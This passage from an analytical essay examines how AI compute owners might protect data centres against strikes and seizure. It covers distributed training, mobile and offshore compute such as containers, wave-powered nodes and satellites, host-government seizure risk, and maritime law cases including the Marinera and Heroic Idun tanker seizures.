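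The table shows how the owner's preparations change the result, assuming that restarting an ordinary run on seven sites takes two days, the last checkpoint is six hours old, and replacing a site takes 180 days.

| Situation | Run finishes on |
|---|---|
| No attack | Day 80 |
| Method like Decoupled DiLoCo; seven sites carry on | Day 86 |
| Ordinary training, with a recent checkpoint at another site | Day 88 |
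| Ordinary training, with all checkpoints at the destroyed site | Day 133 |
| Model split between all eight sites, with no way to rearrange it on seven | Day 260 |

After a single strike, the new method saves only two days over ordinary training with a good checkpoint. That saving depends on the invented restart time, and an owner that had practised restarting might need only an hour. Keeping a copy elsewhere saves far more time, as does being able to run the whole model on fewer sites.

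The method is more useful against repeated disruption. If an attacker cuts the power to one site for one day in every four, and each cut stops an ordinary run for two days, that run makes progress only half the time. With independent islands, the owner loses an eighth of its compute on one day in four, so it still does about 97 per cent of the planned work.

But no method makes up for the lost chips. If the strike on day 40 destroyed four sites instead of one, the remaining four would need until day 120 to finish training, and the owner might prefer to use them for inference.

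### What can be dispersed now

Much of the work on new models doesn't require many sites to cooperate. By Ostrovsky's figures, final training runs are only a minor part of model development, and many experiments are small enough to run at one site. A developer can run different experiments at different sites, so a strike on one site stops only the experiments there.

The table applies these differences to civilian and military work. The military examples are inferred from the type of computing involved, not taken from any published account of how armed forces arrange their computing.

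| Work | Civilian example | Military example | Can the owner disperse it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Bank records | Maps and intelligence files | Yes, if it makes the copies before the attack |
| Inference | Coding assistants | Searching satellite images | Yes, with spare chips and working links |
| Experiments and small models | Testing a new training method | Training a model to recognise vehicles | Yes, one project per site |
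| Reinforcement learning | Training a software agent | Training a planning system | Mostly, but it needs a second site that can take over as trainer |
| Initial training of the largest models | A new frontier model | The same model, for military use | Only in part, because the sites usually depend on one another |

An army that relies on a distant data centre loses its AI tools if the enemy cuts or jams its communications, so it may need a rack or two near the troops as well. A site that small is easy to duplicate, but easier for the enemy to capture, along with the model weights stored there.

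The difficulty of dispersing training matters more in a long war than in a short one. An army can fight for several weeks with the models it already has, if enough chips survive to run them. In a war that lasts years, a country whose largest training sites are destroyed would have to rely on ageing models or on an ally's.

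## Containers, floating platforms and satellites

The data centres hit in 2026 were all fixed buildings. If a data centre can move, an attacker's information about its location can go out of date. Companies already sell AI compute in shipping containers, and they plan to put it on barges, ships, drifting steel hulls and satellites. Most of them want cheap electricity, quick construction or fewer complaints from neighbours, so any protection against missiles is a side effect.

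### When moving helps

Suppose a machine stays in each place for T hours, and an enemy needs D hours to get from a sighting to a strike. If the sighting comes at a random moment of the stay, the chance that the machine is still there when the weapon arrives is:

1 − D/T, or zero if D is greater than T

If a strike arrives six hours after a sighting (D = 6) and the machine moves every 24 hours (T = 24), the machine will still be there only if it was sighted in the first 18 hours of its stay. The chance of that is 18/24, or 75 per cent. If the machine moves every eight hours, the chance falls to 25 per cent.

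Each move also reduces working time. If the machine is offline for M hours while its crew packs it up, drives it away and starts it again, it works T/(T + M) of the time. With T = 8 and M = 24, it works 25 per cent of the time. The table gives more cases, all with D = 6. All the numbers are invented.

| Hours in one place (T) | Chance it is still there | Working share if a move takes 24 hours | Working share if a move takes 2 hours |
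|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0% | 20% | 75% |
| 8 | 25% | 25% | 80% |
| 12 | 50% | 33% | 86% |
| 24 | 75% | 50% | 92% |
| 72 | 92% | 75% | 97% |

A movable machine can be both safe and productive only if moving it takes much less time than a strike. Suppose a move takes two hours. If a strike takes six hours, a machine that stays six hours at each site will always have left before the weapon arrives, and it still works three-quarters of the time. If a strike takes half an hour, the machine can stay only 30 minutes at each site and works a fifth of the time.

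When moves are slow, the owner does better to leave the machines running at separate fixed sites. With T = 8 and M = 24, the owner needs four moving machines to do the work of one stationary machine. Four machines at fixed sites would do four times as much work as the moving fleet, and would still match its output after three were lost.

The formula also rests on assumptions that favour the owner. It assumes that the enemy sees the machine once, at a random moment, and then loses sight of it. But an enemy that photographs the area every two hours will see the machine within two hours of its arrival, and a strike six hours later will catch any machine that stays for more than eight hours. The formula also assumes that the machine is safe on the road and that the weapon flies to a fixed point, whereas Ukrainian drones can steer towards Russian supply trucks. The risk also builds up over time.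 If the enemy sights the machine once in every stay, and each time there is a 25 per cent chance that the machine is still there when the strike arrives, the machine's chance of escaping ten strikes is about 6 per cent.

However, the formula applies only after the enemy has spotted the container. If the container moved last week, the enemy has to search for it again and may not find it.

### Containers on land

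The American company Armada builds movable data centres called Galleons, which range from suitcase-sized units to megawatt-scale ones, according to TechIntelPro's *Armada and Carahsoft Open First Galleon Experience Center at Carahsoft HQ* (2026). Armada lists a 20-foot model that fits into a C-130 military transport plane, a 40-foot model, and the liquid-cooled Leviathan, which has 2.2 megawatts of power and 576 AI chips. The weapons maker Anduril and AWS offer a rival product, Menace. The Washington Times (2026) reported in July that both product lines use standard shipping containers of the kind armed forces already handle.

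Even the Leviathan is small compared with a campus. Matching the 1,246 megawatts of Colossus 2 would take about 570 of them, assuming all their power goes to the computing equipment. A Leviathan still needs a lot of power for something that has to keep moving. A diesel generator burns about a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so running a Leviathan on diesel at full power would take about 13,000 litres a day. An enemy could attack the fuel trucks or follow them. The alternative is a 2.2-megawatt grid connection at every stop, which limits where the machine can go and makes its next stop easier to guess.

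Armada advertises "rapid standup", which doesn't specify a number of hours. M covers more than unpacking. The crew has to save the work in progress, shut down the chips, make the cooling system safe to transport, disconnect the power, drive, and then do most of this in reverse. A small unit with its own generator might take a few hours, but a liquid-cooled one that needs megawatts could easily take a day or more.

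So far, the military has mainly tested the smaller models. In 2025 Armada delivered a Galleon to a US Navy research centre for tests in support of the Fourth Fleet, according to EdgeIR's *U.S. Navy deploys Armada’s mobile edge data center for tactical operations* (2025). Armada says it also worked with the crew of the USS Cooperstown during the naval exercise UNITAS and used a Galleon to process live drone video at an army demonstration in Michigan.

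A container on a warship has two major advantages over one on a lorry. It can operate while the ship sails, so M is close to zero, and the ship's weapons protect it.

The Washington Times (2026) reported in April that computing is needed near the front for speed and remote connectivity, so survival is not the main reason for buying these containers. A machine near the front can analyse hours of drone video and send back only the findings. For its largest computing needs, however, the US Army has chosen very large fixed data centres, which private companies will build and run on army land, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*.

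### What exists at sea

On water, a machine can weigh thousands of tonnes and still move, and the sea cools the chips.

Aikido Technologies, which designs floating wind turbines, wants to put servers inside the turbine's floating base. Wind Systems' *Aikido launches floating data center* describes how the platform would operate, and Windtech International's *Aikido Technologies presents floating offshore wind platform concept* gives its size. The Singapore offshore engineering firm Seatrium has designed a barge that carries six data centre modules, according to Offshore magazine's *Seatrium and Mocean push offshore data center concepts*. The Japanese shipping line Mitsui O.S.K. Lines (MOL) hopes to convert used cargo ships into data centres. The Maritime Executive's *MOL and Karpowership Plan to Convert Car Carriers to Floating Data Centers* (2025) describes one version, powered by a ship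 with generators on board.

*World's First 'Offshore Wind Direct-Linked' Underwater Data Center Goes Online in Shanghai* (Zhang, 2026) describes a data centre that already runs under the sea. Panthalassa, an Oregon company, builds steel hulls, or nodes, that make electricity from waves and steer themselves across the open ocean. Its chief executive, Garth Sheldon-Coulson, explained the design in an interview with Latitude Media.

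| Design | Power | Movement | Links to shore | Crew | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aikido wind platform | 10–12 MW of computing each | None, moored | Grid connection, used mainly in summer | On board for days at a time | Small test unit due in 2026, first commercial project in 2028 |
| Seatrium barge | 30 MW | None, moored to a jetty and has no engine | Through the jetty | Can board from the jetty | Design approved in principle |
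| MOL ship | 20–72 MW | Moored in use, could sail once disconnected | Power ship alongside or supply from land | Can board in port | Feasibility studies, service in 2027 or later |
| Shanghai pod | 2.3 MW now, 24 MW planned | None, fixed to the seabed | Power cables | Control centre on land | Operating |
| Panthalassa node | 0.2–1 MW each | Always moving, perhaps at walking pace | Satellite | None | Prototypes tested, first commercial model due in 2027 |

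Of these five, only the Shanghai data centre does regular work, and it has less than 0.2 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. Zhang reported in February 2026 that it was running, while China Daily's *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center* (2026) puts the official start in May. The Chinese company HiCloud had already opened a commercial underwater data centre off Hainan in 2023, according to the University of Georgia's *China Opens World’s First Wind-Powered Underwater Data Center*.

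The other projects are less advanced than some of the announcements suggest. Seatrium's approval came from Bureau Veritas, one of the societies that inspect and certify ships. *Offshore Data Centers*, a brochure from another such society, ABS, describes approval in principle as "early-stage validation" of a concept, so a company can get it before building anything. Aikido's test unit will have only 100 kilowatts, about a hundredth of a full platform, according to ITPro's *‘Panthalassa has opened the ocean frontier’*. Opheim, writing for the Norwegian test site that is to receive the unit, expects it during 2026 (*Aikido to Realize World-First AI-Wind Hybrid at METCentre*).

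MOL has also signed an agreement with Hitachi to convert ships into data centres. Hitachi (2026) says a conversion would take about a year, but in March the partners still had to check whether there was enough demand. NYK's *Parties Sign MoU to Realize Offshore Floating Green Data Center* (2025) describes an even smaller project, a planned trial in Yokohama of a data centre on an 80-metre float near a pier, powered by solar panels and batteries.

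### Moored and submerged sites

In the formula, a moored platform is equivalent to a building, because T is measured in years and the chance that the platform is still there when a missile arrives is practically 100 per cent. Seatrium calls its barge relocatable, and Hitachi says its ships are easy to move "in response to shifts in demand". Both can probably move fast enough to follow customer demand, which changes over months, but not to avoid a missile, which arrives in minutes or hours.

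Slow relocation could still help in a long war. AWS lost its first zone in Bahrain on 1 March and its second in April. A data centre on a ship in a Bahraini port could have left in between, covering about 670 kilometres a day at 15 knots. But to get out of the Gulf it would have had to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, within easy reach of Iran, which might have been more dangerous than staying. A barge without an engine would also have needed tugs. A ship that takes its electricity from land or another vessel can do little computing on the way, so M would include the whole voyage and the time needed to connect it on arrival.

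Movable power might be more useful than movable compute. Karpowership, the power ship company working with MOL, reports more than 7,000 megawatts of generating capacity worldwide. If an attack cut a coastal data centre off from the grid, a power ship could replace some of the supply while the owner waited for new equipment, provided that the port had a working connection to the site.

Offshore wind platforms spread the compute over many hulls. Each platform provides 10 to 12 megawatts, so a gigawatt would take 83 to 100 of them. Each has its own turbine and battery, so a platform that lost its grid connection would run for fewer hours but not stop completely. However, the hulls would probably be together in one wind farm, in an area that a government has already marked on a public map. They would also need data links, and if they all used the same cable, losing it would cut off all of them.

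Seawater hides a submerged pod from cameras and keeps aerial drones from reaching it. It doesn't hide the construction work, and any pod that gets its power from outside depends on cables and on equipment above water. Moving a pod is a major operation, and one like the Shanghai module can't be moved quickly. When engineers installed that module, a crane ship lowered it into a frame of seabed piles with 0.18 metres of clearance, at 0.1 metres per minute. At that speed, lowering it ten metres takes an hour and 40 minutes.

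Sealed pods cope well with ordinary faults. Microsoft's Project Natick kept 864 servers about 36 metres underwater off the Orkney Islands from 2018 to 2020. According to Picano and Niyato's *Surveying the Evolution from Offshore Data Centers to Autonomous Oceanic Computing*, they failed about one-eighth as often as servers in comparable facilities on land. The project team attributed this to filling the pod with nitrogen instead of ordinary air and to having nobody inside to disturb the machines. Because the pod was sealed, nobody could repair a server without raising the whole pod. After an attack on a data centre on land, the owner can send technicians into the undamaged halls the next morning, but the owner of a flooded pod would probably have to replace everything in it.

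### Nodes that move while they work

The Panthalassa node comes closest to a data centre that is always moving, so that an enemy cannot rely on its last known position. It is a steel hull 10 to 30 metres wide at the top, reaching 70 to 100 metres down. A tug tows it on its side perhaps 50 miles out to sea, where it tips upright. As the hull bobs, its shape forces seawater up into a reservoir, and the water runs back through a turbine. The lower part of the hull pushes water backwards with every bob, which drives the node forward, so the operators only have to steer. The chips sit in a sealed compartment cooled by the sea, and the node sends results to land through Starlink.

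The node computes while it moves, so M is close to zero and the owner loses no output by keeping it moving constantly. Its protection depends on how far it gets in D hours. Sheldon-Coulson says that a node takes a week or two to come home, depending on the distance. If one that was 800 kilometres out took ten days, it would average about 3.3 kilometres per hour. Six hours after a sighting, it would be at most 20 kilometres away. A missile aimed at the old position would miss, but an aircraft could search a circle of that radius. *Portland's Panthalassa raises $250M more for wave powered data centers* (Turoczy, 2026) reports that the nodes keep themselves within a designated operating area, which would also limit how much ocean the enemy had to search.

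The number of nodes would protect the compute far more than their speed would. Sheldon-Coulson gives a capacity of 200 kilowatts to one megawatt per node, so a gigawatt would take between 1,000 and 5,000 nodes. At 400 kilowatts, which he expects to be the most economical size for most uses, it would take 2,500. If an attacker found all 2,500 and fired 200 weapons, each with a 30 per cent chance of disabling its target, it would disable about 60 nodes and the owner would keep 97.6 per cent of its compute. If the same compute were split among ten fixed sites, the owner would keep 0.1 per cent after the same attack. To disable half of the 2,500 nodes, the attacker would need more than 4,000 weapons. By Epoch AI's estimate of server costs, each node would carry about $10 million of equipment, so an attacker might be willing to spend one missile on it but not many.

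No such fleet exists yet. The Jerusalem Post's *Floating power plant, AI data center to launch off Washington coast* reports that Panthalassa's current model, Ocean 3, generates about 30 kilowatts. One node could not power a standard Nvidia rack, and a gigawatt would take more than 33,000 nodes. Sheldon-Coulson had planned to start launching the series in October, but in early December 2026 Ocean 3 was still at its last stop before going to sea. The next model, Ocean 4, is due in 2027 and would generate about 200 kilowatts, the bottom of the range. Larger nodes for the southern oceans are planned for 2028.

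Panthalassa has made more progress than most of its competitors. It tested prototypes at sea in 2021 and 2024. In November 2026 it opened a factory in Vancouver, Washington, to build nodes on an assembly line instead of one at a time, according to OPB's *Vancouver gets a factory for floating wave-energy data centers* (2026). A month later it raised another $250 million. The Scottish company Mocean Energy is less advanced. It aims for units of 500 kilowatts to one megawatt from 2030, but the one it tested at sea produced about 10 kilowatts, according to TechSpot's *The race to build AI data centers at sea faces rough waters* (2026).

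A full fleet would match a campus in power, but a company that had one would still need its large fixed sites to train new models. Sheldon-Coulson says the nodes are unsuited to traditional training, which needs 100-megawatt clusters with tight connections between the chips. Neighbouring nodes can exchange data by radio, but he doesn't regard this as important for most uses. He envisages using the nodes for inference that runs for minutes or hours, such as AI agents working on software, where the extra delay of about a tenth of a second hardly matters. They could also produce attempts for reinforcement learning and send them to a training cluster on land.

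### Finding, reaching and repairing compute at sea

Mocean's chief executive, Cameron McNatt, told The Wall Street Journal that his units would sit so low in the water that they would "basically be invisible" to people on the shore. Sheldon-Coulson similarly says that a node looks very small once you are out at sea with it. Neither remark covers how well aircraft or radar satellites could find one. Four-metre waves would make a search harder, but a node transmits to satellites around the clock, and anybody can see it when it has to return to port for new chips.

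A node several hundred miles offshore is beyond the reach of arsonists, protesters and small drones launched from land. Only a ship, submarine, aircraft or long-range weapon can get there, which mostly limits the danger to states. But a node is an easy target for anyone who can reach it, because it has no crew, guards or air defence, and protecting 2,500 nodes with warships is not feasible. Any crew that came alongside could also try to take the chips and model weights, whether or not the law allowed them to board.

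Platforms near the coast are closer to help, but also to the enemy. Even near the coast, a vessel travelling at 20 knots would need nearly nine hours to reach a platform 200 miles away, and by then a fire would have either burned out or destroyed the platform.

The sea also limits repairs. Picano and Niyato cite a study of an offshore wind site in the North Sea:

| Way to get there | Highest waves it can handle | Share of the year in which crews could reach the site |
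|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crew boat | 1.5–1.8 metres | 65% |
| Larger service vessel | 3.2 metres | 84% |
| Helicopter | Depends on wind and visibility | 91% |

In January, crews sometimes could not get there for five days in a row. Lifting a heavy module from a ship onto a platform needs calmer water than putting people aboard. Aikido says its maintenance would be about as quick as at an ordinary data centre. That may be true in July, but an enemy can choose to attack in January, when repairs might have to wait days for calmer water.

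Repair is harder still for Panthalassa, because its nodes need the waves that keep repair ships away. In the southern oceans, where it wants to put its largest nodes, Sheldon-Coulson says waves average four metres or more and hardly ever drop below three. An ordinary crew boat could never work there, and the larger service vessel could do so only on the calmest days. A broken node therefore has to return by itself or wait for a tow. In peacetime this may be acceptable. In Sheldon-Coulson's models, which allow for failing chips, the nodes are available only about 1 per cent less of the time than servers on land. But the models don't include attacks, and a node with a hole in its hull may not be able to steer. If an attack damaged hundreds of nodes at once, the supply of tugs and port space would limit how quickly they could be recovered and repaired.

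Storms threaten the hulls as well as the repair crews. Mocean's unit generated electricity in waves of up to 40 feet (12 metres) during a trial of more than a year, and Panthalassa's prototypes have survived for weeks at a time. The companies want their equipment to last for years without maintenance, which would give salt water, marine growth and repeated storms more time to damage it than they had in these tests. Losses would not be independent, because one storm can hit a whole group of nodes on the same day.

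The connection to land is a bigger common-cause risk. Laying a cable far out to sea can use up a project's budget before the technology is proven, Bryson Robertson of the University of Victoria told The Wall Street Journal, so most designs for the open ocean rely on satellites. If all 2,500 nodes use one satellite network, a failure of that network cuts them all off. They can finish the work they have, but they cannot deliver it or receive more. Unless the owner has another channel, it also cannot steer or recall the nodes. A second, independent network would reduce this risk. Attackers have already targeted a satellite network on land, when they tried to burn Starlink equipment in Vilnius in October 2026.

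### Satellites

A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes, but this movement gives it no protection under the formula, which applies only if the enemy doesn't know where the machine will go next. Anyone who has tracked a satellite for a short time can calculate where it will be in six hours. The satellite can change its path, but every change uses fuel, and other countries will soon work out the new orbit.

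Altitude protects a data centre more than speed does. An orbital data centre would be out of reach of the kinds of drones that hit AWS and Yandex, and only the United States, Russia, China and India have destroyed satellites with missiles in tests. Seizing one would be harder still, because an attacker would need a spacecraft that could reach the satellite, grab it and bring the chips back to Earth intact. However, The Washington Times (2026) reports that some specialists warn orbital data centres could become attractive targets for anti-satellite weapons. It adds that their growth would probably depend on whether the US Space Force and other military services could protect them.

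So far there is very little AI computing in orbit to protect. In December 2025 the startup Starcloud reportedly became the first to train an AI model in space, using an Nvidia chip on a satellite. Large orbital data centres would have to shed heat without air or water, and technicians could rarely reach them. SpaceX, whose chief executive, Elon Musk, is a prominent supporter of the idea, told investors before its stock market listing that its orbital computing projects "may not achieve commercial viability". Companies must disclose such risks before listing, so the warning is only weak evidence that SpaceX itself doubts the projects.

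At an invented figure of 100 kilowatts of computing power per satellite, a gigawatt would need 10,000 satellites. Shooting them down one at a time would be hopeless, for the same reason as with the nodes at sea. An attacker would instead target something they all share, such as the ground stations that send them work or the software that controls them. A single nuclear explosion in space could also disable many satellites. In 1962 Starfish Prime, an American nuclear test about 400 kilometres up, crippled several satellites that were nowhere near the explosion.

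Debris from a destroyed satellite stays in orbit and can hit other satellites, whoever owns them. A country with thousands of satellites therefore has a strong reason not to start shooting, while a country with missiles but few satellites has much less to lose.

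## Seizing a data centre on land or at sea

Dispersing or moving data centres affects the risk of seizure differently from the risk of strikes, because the party most likely to seize one is the host government, which doesn't need to find the site or fight its way in.

### What the seizer wants

A seizer may want the service the site provides, its chips, its model weights, or only to keep all of these from the owner.

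| Aim | What the seizer needs | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Run the service | Working machines, power, cooling, software, readable weights and skilled staff | Withdraw staff, passwords and software support |
| Take the chips | Undamaged racks and a place that can power and cool them | Refuse spare parts, or lock the chips if they have that function |
| Take the weights | One readable copy | Encrypt the weights and keep the key elsewhere |
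| Deny the site to the owner | Control of the gate or the power supply | Use spare capacity at other sites |

Denying the owner use of a data centre is the easiest kind of seizure. A government can put guards at the gate or tell the utility to switch off the power, and neither requires people who understand the machines.

If the owner encrypts the stored weights and keeps the key in another country, someone who carries off the disks cannot use the weights without the key. But a site that is answering requests holds usable weights in its chips' memory until the power goes off. Some AI chips can shield data even while they process it, but it is uncertain how well this would protect the weights from a state that had the hardware and years to study it.

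Encryption has a drawback too. If a site must fetch its key from abroad every time it starts, it cannot restart after a power cut while the undersea cables are down. An owner in the Gulf might fear both seizure and cut cables, and keeping the key abroad to guard against seizure makes a cable cut more damaging.

An owner that still has a connection to the site can also wipe the model weights and cancel passwords. Locking the chips would require a function built into the hardware. For example, chips might stop working unless the owner renewed their permission every month, so the owner would not need to contact the site during the seizure. But this would create a new common-cause risk, because anyone who stole the means of refusing permission could shut down all of the owner's sites.

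Withholding spare parts works slowly. If 1 per cent of the working chips at a seized site fail each month and the seizer cannot replace them, 79 per cent will still work after two years. A broken cooling controller could stop a whole hall much sooner. So could the departure of the foreign engineers who run it, because the new operator may need weeks or months to reinstall the software and learn how the site works.

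Anyone who seized a cluster of 100,000 chips and wanted to use it elsewhere would have to move about 1,400 of Nvidia's standard racks and supply them with 150 to 200 megawatts at their destination. A relocatable data centre is much easier to steal, because whoever captures it can move it as easily as its owner could. Armada's 2.2-megawatt Leviathan, for example, would hold about $57 million of equipment, based on Epoch AI's estimate of server costs.

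### What a host government can do

Governments have several legal ways to take control of a data centre on their territory. A court order can make a company hand over records, keep a service running or leave its equipment where it is. A government can also requisition the data centre, which means taking over its use temporarily, usually in an emergency, or nationalise it, which transfers ownership to the state. International law generally allows a state to nationalise foreign property for a public purpose if it pays compensation, but compensation is of little use to an AI developer that cannot buy replacement compute.

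Most governments would probably try pressure before seizure. They can delay a permit, refuse visas to engineers or threaten to cut the power, and a company with a multibillion-dollar site cannot easily leave. Brookings warns that host states could use foreign sites as leverage in diplomatic disputes if a large part of American AI comes to depend on them, and that the cost of relocating would make this leverage hard to remove. This is a practical question because President Trump announced agreements in May 2025 for frontier AI data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

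Gulf governments have used their sovereign wealth funds to buy stakes in AI infrastructure, so a Gulf state that seized an American data centre might damage its own investments. It would also deter future investors and risk losing access to new American chips. These are good reasons to expect restraint in peacetime. They are weaker if a government thinks it is fighting for survival, or if a new government doesn't care about its predecessor's investments.

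Mobility helps an owner only if the machines leave before a government decides to keep them. After that, the government can stop them at the border, because a container must get through customs and a ship in port normally needs clearance to sail.

### Johor and Taiwan

Vogt and Kollars, in a Modern War Institute article, describe how a third country might press a host government to act against a data centre's owner. American, Chinese and other companies have built many data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, because Singapore has little room left. Vogt and Kollars find it hard to imagine China attacking Malaysia directly, but they think that in a wider regional war it might use diplomatic pressure or other coercion to make Malaysia deny American firms access to their data centres. China might also try to restrict the flow of data from Johor to Singapore, which provides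 logistical support to the American armed forces.

In their other scenario, China captures the new data centres in southern Taiwan. Most analysts expect an invading force to target the major ports or the area around Taipei, in the north, but the data centres and new cable landings could also draw troops south.

China's gain is less certain than the scenario suggests. To run the data centres in place, it would need electricity, water and skilled operators, all of which might be scarce in Taiwan after an invasion. The retreating owner could wipe the model weights and wreck the chips. Even if everything survived, the site would become a target for Taiwan's allies, who previously had good reason to spare it. China might gain more by moving the racks to the mainland than by running them in Taiwan, and it would benefit from denying them to Taiwan even if they never worked again.

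Under the law of war, the Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid an occupier to confiscate private property, but allow it to requisition what its army needs and to seize equipment for transmitting news. The occupier must return the seized equipment and pay compensation when peace comes. Whether a data centre counts as such equipment is debatable, and an occupier is likely to choose the interpretation that favours it.

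Dispersing data centres within one country does not protect them from an army that occupies the whole country. Ten sites on an island would survive missiles better than one, but an army that occupied the island would capture all ten. Vogt and Kollars also raise the possibility that Russia might seize AI data centres during a campaign against Europe, many of which are being built in the Nordic countries. An army that took only a border region would capture only the sites there, so distance from the border would matter more than the number of sites.

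### One host country or ten

An owner has to spread its sites across countries to limit what any one government can take. Suppose the owner divides its compute evenly among the sites, and each host government has an independent 5 per cent chance of seizing the site on its territory over some period.

| Host countries | Chance that at least one seizes a site | Share of compute lost in each seizure | Average loss |
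|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 20% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 5% |

As with sabotage, dispersal doesn't change the average loss. With ten host countries, the owner is eight times as likely to suffer a seizure as with one, but losing everything becomes almost impossible. Each government also has less bargaining power, because it can threaten only a tenth of the owner's compute.

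In the same table, dispersal only increases the risk to model weights. If every site holds a copy that a seizer could read, one seizure is enough to expose the model, and the chance of at least one seizure rises from 5 to 40 per cent. An owner can therefore sensibly spread its chips over many countries but keep its best model in a few, and could run older or smaller models at the other sites. Brookings similarly asks which kinds of work belong in which countries, rather than whether to build abroad at all.

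Assuming that all hosts are equally risky overstates the benefit of dispersal. A company will usually start with the governments it trusts most. If the first five hosts each have a 2 per cent chance of seizing their site and the next five have an 8 per cent chance, going from five countries to ten raises the average loss from 2 to 5 per cent. Governments also do not always act independently. If a great power can put pressure on five of the ten at the same time, as China might in South-East Asia, the owner could lose half its compute in a week.

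An owner that keeps all its data centres in its home country avoids foreign hosts, but its own government can then seize them all. That government can also use its power over the company's managers and bank accounts to control sites abroad.

### Who has authority at sea

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, gives some state authority over nearly everything that floats, so putting compute at sea is unlikely to remove the need for a host government. Which state has authority depends on where the data centre is and whether it counts as a ship.

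A coastal state is sovereign in its territorial sea, much as it is on land. The territorial sea extends up to 12 nautical miles (22 kilometres) from the coast, and the state's exclusive economic zone (EEZ) can extend to 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres). Foreign ships may sail freely in the EEZ, but the coastal state has exclusive jurisdiction over installations that serve an economic purpose and over artificial islands. It also has the sole right to exploit the zone's resources, including energy from water, currents and winds. The high seas lie beyond the EEZ, and no state may claim them.

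On the high seas, Article 92 puts a ship under the exclusive jurisdiction of its flag state, the country that registered it, except where a treaty provides otherwise. The main exceptions are in Article 110, on the right of visit. A warship may board a foreign merchant ship if it has reasonable grounds to suspect one of five things:

- piracy
- slave trading
- unauthorised broadcasting, if the warship's state has jurisdiction over it
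- that the ship has no nationality
- that the ship really has the same nationality as the warship.

Training or running an AI model is not on the list. The broadcasting ground covers only radio and television programmes for the general public, so it doesn't apply to a floating data centre that sends answers to its customers by satellite.

Warships have complete immunity from every state except their own, and so do state ships used only for non-commercial government work. A navy's floating data centre could have this immunity, but a commercial one could not, even if it had government customers.

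### The Skipper and the Marinera

On 10 December 2025, the US Coast Guard, with support from the Navy and the Marines, boarded the oil tanker Skipper in international waters and seized it under a warrant from an American judge. The tanker appeared to be registered in Guyana, but Guyana denied this, which left the ship without a nationality.

Warships may board a stateless ship to check its status, but states disagree about what they may do next. Just Security's *Maritime Law Enforcement on the High Seas* explains that some states, including the United States, hold that any state may enforce its own laws on board. Others require a further connection, such as the nationality of the crew or the owners. Cornell Overfield, an analyst at the American research organisation CNA, lists France, Britain, New Zealand and India among the countries that have taken positions similar to the American one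 since 2010.

The second tanker is harder to fit into these rules. In December 2025, the United States began chasing the Bella 1, which claimed Guyana's flag. During the chase, its crew painted a Russian flag on the hull, its owners entered it in a Russian register, and its name changed to Marinera. Russia asked the United States to stop the pursuit. Britain helped track the ship, and on 7 January 2026 American forces boarded and seized it about 190 miles south of Iceland. The White House said it had "deemed" the ship stateless for flying a false flag.

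McLaughlin (2026), in *A Law of the Sea Assessment of the U.S. boarding*, finds the US seizure of the Marinera difficult to justify under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. A ship may not change its flag during a voyage unless there is a real transfer of ownership or change of registry, but Russia said it had registered the Marinera under its own law. The Convention also requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but courts have required little to establish one, and other states may not reject a flag merely because the flag state supervises its ships badly. A ship that uses two flags for convenience counts as stateless, but the US government never explained which second flag the Marinera still had.

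McLaughlin accepts that the two governments may know something they have not published, and takes Britain's participation as a sign that there may be some legal basis. Overfield considers the argument that the ship had no nationality because its Russian registration was only temporary, pending inspections, but he calls it tenuous. If Russia sued, it would probably have to sue Britain. The United States has not ratified the Convention, so the Convention's tribunal would probably find that it had no jurisdiction over the United States.

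The two cases show that a floating data centre needs valid registration, but that registration does not guarantee protection from seizure. The United States seized the Skipper, which had no valid flag, with little legal difficulty. It also seized the Marinera, which flew the flag of Russia, a nuclear power that had objected in advance. Other shipowners still seem to value a Russian flag, since dozens of tankers have reportedly moved to the Russian register.

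### The Heroic Idun

A court can punish an unlawful seizure, but it may take years. On 12 August 2022, a naval vessel from Equatorial Guinea stopped the Marshall Islands-flagged supertanker Heroic Idun in the exclusive economic zone of neighbouring São Tomé and Príncipe. Nigeria had asked for the tanker's arrest, saying it had entered Nigerian waters illegally to load oil. The naval crew announced that they had "orders to shoot" and made the tanker follow them to port.

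Equatorial Guinea held the ship and crew for 92 days and fined the captain about €2 million. The owners paid, but Equatorial Guinea then handed the ship and crew to Nigeria, which kept them until 27 May 2023.

Three years later, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) ruled for the Marshall Islands. ITLOS's *The M/T “Heroic Idun” (No. 2) Case* (2026) summarises the judgment. Equatorial Guinea argued that it had seized the ship to act against piracy, but Nigeria had sent it no report of an attack on another ship, and it had made no inquiries of its own in the roughly 60 hours before the seizure. The judges found that Equatorial Guinea had violated the freedom of navigation and the flag state's exclusive jurisdiction. They also ruled that a coastal state may not penalise a foreign ship merely for entering its EEZ without permission or for not displaying a flag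 there.

The chamber awarded the amount of the fine plus about $12.1 million, including $5.9 million for lost hire. Reed Smith, a law firm that worked for the winning side, says this is the tribunal's highest award. *Republic of the Marshall Islands Maritime Administrator Welcomes HEROIC IDUN Judgment* (2026) says the country had never before needed to bring such a case.

The judgment makes it legally safer for a ship carrying compute to pass through a foreign EEZ. But the ruling came almost four years after the seizure. If AI chips lost a quarter of their value a year, a shipload would by then be worth about a third of its original price. Compensation could cover that loss, but it could not undo the lead a rival had gained in the meantime or restore the secrecy of any model weights on board. The case also went to court only because both states agreed to submit it.

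The judges rejected one of the Marshall Islands' claims, finding no general duty to tell a flag state when another state takes action against one of its ships. The operator of an uncrewed vessel might therefore learn of a seizure only when it lost contact with the vessel.

### Capture in wartime

These limits on boarding apply in peacetime. In an international war, each side's warships may capture the other's merchant ships anywhere outside neutral waters. They may also stop and search neutral ships, and capture those that carry military goods to the enemy or break a blockade. A prize court, a domestic court set up for the purpose, then decides whether the capture was lawful.

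A government that uses these powers must also accept their legal consequences. Overfield examines whether the United States could defend the Marinera seizure as the capture of a prize during a blockade of Venezuela. To do so, it would have to acknowledge that it was in an armed conflict with Venezuela and bring the ship before a prize court. It would also find it harder to deny prisoner-of-war status to Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader it had captured. He considers this defence the least coherent of the American arguments.

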